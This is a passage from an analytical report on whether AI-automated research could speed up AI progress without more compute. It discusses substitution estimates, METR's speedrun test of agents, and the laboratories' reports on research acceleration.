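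The two answers together are evidence about substitution, because a tenfold cut in compute slows research more than a tenfold increase speeds it up only if the inputs are complements. The table shows what the CES formula implies for three pairs of answers. The calculations are not Kokotajlo and Lifland's.

| Pace with a tenth of the compute | Pace with ten times the compute | ρ | Weight on compute | Maximum speed |
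|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (six safety researchers) | 1.18 (same group) | −0.58 | 0.12 | about 38 |
| 0.4 (adjusted) | 1.5 (within the poll's band) | −0.5 | 0.27 | 14 |
| 0.4 (adjusted) | 2 (top of the band) | −0.19 | 0.35 | almost 300 |

All three pairs of answers suggest that compute and labor are complements, which favors the sceptics. But the ceiling jumps from 14 to almost 300 when one answer changes from 1.5 to 2, and informal polls are too imprecise to distinguish those answers. The six safety researchers' answers imply a σ of about 0.63, lower than the manufacturing figure that Erdil and Barnett used, yet their ceiling is still as high as 38 because they gave compute so little weight. Researchers were also probably thinking of their own projects, where one person may soon run out of uses for ten times the compute, while a company can spread it over many teams.

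Forethought's five interviewees answered the opposite question, how much 900 times the cognitive labor would speed up AI progress. Their answers ranged from 1.5 to 20 times the current overall pace, with a geometric mean of about 5. Since roughly half of that progress comes from growing training compute, Kokotajlo and Lifland doubled the figure to estimate the effect on software. Under equal weights, the original speed-up of 5 implies a ρ of about −0.4, which is the sceptics' value, while the doubled figure of 10 implies about −0.2, the bottom of Davidson's preferred range.

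### Experiments in place of opinions

Ho and Whitfill proposed three kinds of experiment to replace this guesswork. In the first, a laboratory or funder would give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how much they discover. The second would test whether algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones. The third would measure how much software progress comes from better training data and how much from better algorithms. If most of it came from data, they might think an explosion less likely.

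Assigning compute budgets at random would come closest to measuring σ, because the compute a researcher receives would no longer depend on her ability. The experiment would need at least three widely spaced budgets, since two can show that compute helps but not whether its value falls off as fast as complementarity predicts. It would also probably last only months, too short a time for researchers who have just lost most of their chips to invent methods that suit their situation, so it would measure a short-run σ. A high value would therefore be strong evidence for Davidson, while a low one would not refute his argument about adaptation.

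Ho and Whitfill did not expect experiments to settle the matter, because researchers would still have to interpret the results with models that may be wrong. Also, only a few companies have enough chips to test an idea at the scale of the largest training runs. As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published a trial that assigned compute budgets at random. Gundlach and colleagues' comparison of transformers with LSTMs comes closest to the proposed test of scale, and the compute saving it measured grew with the size of the run.

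### Do small findings hold for large models?

Josephson and his colleagues at XLab had approached the same question in 2025 by sorting algorithmic advances into two groups. Compute-independent advances help small models as well as large ones. Compute-dependent advances do little for small models, or even harm them, and become useful only at scale. To classify the advances, the team traced which techniques remained in use across successive generations of the GPT, BERT, LLaMA and DeepSeek model families, and tested several on a reduced version of GPT-2 with 165 million parameters.

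The researchers measured each technique by how much more compute a model without it would need to predict text equally well. Three compute-independent techniques together gave a gain of about 3.5 times. Multi-query attention, which saves memory, gave no gain in training the small model, although it became important as models grew. Based on the literature, the researchers estimated that the transformer gave a gain of 10 to 50 times at large scale.

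Josephson concluded that compute-dependent advances account for perhaps 99% of the historical gain, but that share depends on how one counts. Efficiency gains multiply, so counting doublings is more natural. The three modest techniques' combined gain of 3.5 times is 1.8 doublings, and the transformer's 10 to 50 times is 3.3 to 5.6. The three techniques therefore supplied between a quarter and a third of the combined progress from these four advances. The compute-dependent group is also narrow, because nearly all its members were the transformer and its derivatives. The team trained models at only one size, so it had to rely on other people's work to judge how techniques behave in larger models.

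Josephson also replied to Davidson's point that software progress had not slowed even though the world could run fewer near-frontier experiments. He argued that the meaning of "small" had shifted. An experiment on a few hundred modern chips is small beside the training run for GPT-4 but huge by earlier standards, and it probably gives enough signal to identify a compute-dependent advance. This explains the history well, but it also partly supports Davidson. If experiments need only reach some fixed scale to identify an advance, rather than a fixed fraction of the largest run, more efficient software would let a laboratory run more of them without more chips.

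At least one finding from a small model has clearly held up after a very large increase in scale. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) describes the history of Muon, an optimizer (the procedure that adjusts a model's internal values during training). Contributors to the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, developed Muon in October 2024 and cut the training time by 21%. Developers of much larger models then adopted it, including those of Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters compared with the contest model's 124 million. One success doesn't show how many other small-model findings failed to transfer, which a proper scaling experiment would count.

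### Agents on a training-speed task

The speedrun has since been used to test AI agents as researchers too. Contestants must train the model to a fixed standard on eight chips of a set type, but may change almost anything else. Between May 2024 and April 2026 they set 82 records and cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR (2026) used the contest to estimate an "expenditure horizon", the budget below which an AI agent makes more progress than a human and above which it makes less.

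To estimate the cost of human progress, METR interviewed two prolific contributors, who recalled spending 142 hours on six records that together cut training time by 9.8%. An AI model's estimates from public information were roughly similar. Assuming a wage of $150 an hour, METR settled on a cost of $2,500 for each 1% improvement. It then gave agents built on six AI models up to $10,000 each, including the cost of chips, and let them work for up to five days with 32 chips, starting from a record set in March 2026.

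The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR reran their solutions. Claude Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1% faster, which gave horizons of $3,300 and $2,300. METR estimated that people had put about $250,000 worth of labor into the contest, so it judged the agents' effect on progress minimal. The horizon depends heavily on the assumed cost of human work. For Opus 4.8, it falls to $120 if people can achieve a 1% improvement for $1,000 and rises to $14,400 if they need $10,000. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* noted that METR had not tested the newest models at the time, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

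The contest's human contributors appear to work under different constraints from a leading laboratory. One told METR, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." A cost estimate supports him. A contributor with 18 records had spent about $3,000 on chips. If each record took him 24 hours, the average for the six that METR asked about, his time was worth about $65,000, so compute was less than 5% of the total cost. Ho and Whitfill put compute's share at OpenAI at about two-thirds. Ideas can clearly be what limits progress when an experiment takes minutes. But METR warned that some algorithms for large models may need millions of dollars of compute to verify, and the dispute is mostly about those.

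The contest also supports Davidson's optimism about better judgment. One contributor spent about three days trying some 30 ideas, and only one worked. Someone who could have picked that idea in advance would have needed a small fraction of the experiments.

Chips made up 70 to 90% of the agents' costs in most runs. If compute and labor are complements, compute's share should rise when labor becomes cheap. But METR attributed the high share to its own setup, which gave agents constant access to chips that they probably wasted. The agents also seem to have substituted compute for cognitive labor by using trial and error in place of thought, whereas an explosion needs labor to substitute for compute. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants of its solution, mostly by adjusting a few settings, and the contest's maintainer described much of the agents' work as "fiddling with knobs". The test can't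 separate these effects because METR did not vary the agents' supply of chips independently of their budget.

Cunningham and Shetty offer a reason why agents' progress levels off that has nothing to do with compute. They compare research to picking apples from a tree, where people can reach every apple and agents can reach only a share λ (here the agents' reach, and unrelated to the exponent for duplicated research). After spending x_H on people and x_A on agents, the share of apples still on the tree is

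λ e^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − λ) e^(−r_H x_H)

where r_H and r_A are how fast people and agents find apples. If agents can reach 40% of the apples and nobody else picks any, 60% remain however much a laboratory spends on agents. Running the same agent twice does not give twice the progress, as it would with a second person who could reach the whole tree. Each better generation of agents brings a jump, after which progress returns to the human rate.

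This is a problem for forecasts that treat a million copies of an AI model as a million researchers, and it would look like a shortage of compute to anyone who saw only the flattening curve. It applies to agents with limited reach, and the theoretical model can still produce an explosion if each generation improves the next by more than it was improved. Cunningham and Shetty left compute for experiments out of the model and called its importance arguable. They suspect that agents will find it hardest to improve pre-training, the initial training on large amounts of text, because testing whether a change works at scale is so expensive.

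### What the laboratories report

Anthropic and OpenAI can observe automated research more directly than anyone else, but most of what they published in 2026 concerns labor alone. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports a test in which a model has to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a 3-fold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4-fold. Anthropic cautions that the speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code is and does not represent a real gain in training speed. The starting code matters a great deal, since the gain was only 1.5% in the speedrun, where people had already spent two years improving the code.

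Anthropic's engineers were also merging 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The fourfold productivity gain its staff reported was the median answer of 130 people in its research teams. Anthropic thinks the eightfold figure overstates the productivity gain and expects that the true gain in March was somewhat below fourfold. In a note for METR, Thomas Kwa argued that the eightfold increase in code implies that coding agents alone had more than doubled individual researchers' productivity. According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the fourfold claim, taken literally, means that Anthropic should be indifferent between its AI tools and having every technical employee do four hours of work for each hour worked now.

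Even an exact figure would be almost no help in estimating σ, because a modest increase in labor speeds up research almost as much under a low ceiling as under none. With equal weights, four times the labor gives 1.8 times the pace if ρ is −0.4 and twice the pace in the Cobb-Douglas case. That gap is small next to the differences among Anthropic's own productivity estimates, which vary by a factor of two or more.

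Faster research should eventually show up in the models themselves. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview tracks this with the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The later Claude Opus 4.7 was on the trend from before Mythos Preview, so the large gains that staff reported had not yet produced a lasting acceleration on this measure. The index lags because it reflects better research only after a new model exists. Slow progress could come from weak uplift as easily as from scarce chips.

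OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that it had built an automated research intern, a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) presents this as a step toward an automated AI researcher, which the company wants by March 2028. OpenAI counted 3.1 workdays of agent work for each human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this ratio shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. The ratio also leaves out how many experiments the agents ran and what those cost, so it has no bearing on σ.

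Anthropic's account of an experiment with autonomous agents is more informative about compute. The agents studied whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best expected performance in about a week. The agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of compute. But the result did not carry over cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells, a weakness of small experiments that sceptics emphasise.

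Anthropic also reports that human review became a bottleneck once AI wrote most of the code, and that staff had many more new ideas than the company could pursue. Running an experiment, it adds, now takes almost no human time but still uses compute. Anthropic expects that if AI systems built their successors without people, the pace of progress would depend entirely on the availability of compute or on how fast AI finds more efficient algorithms. Davidson and the sceptics could both accept this expectation, since they disagree about how far more efficient algorithms could make up for the missing chips.
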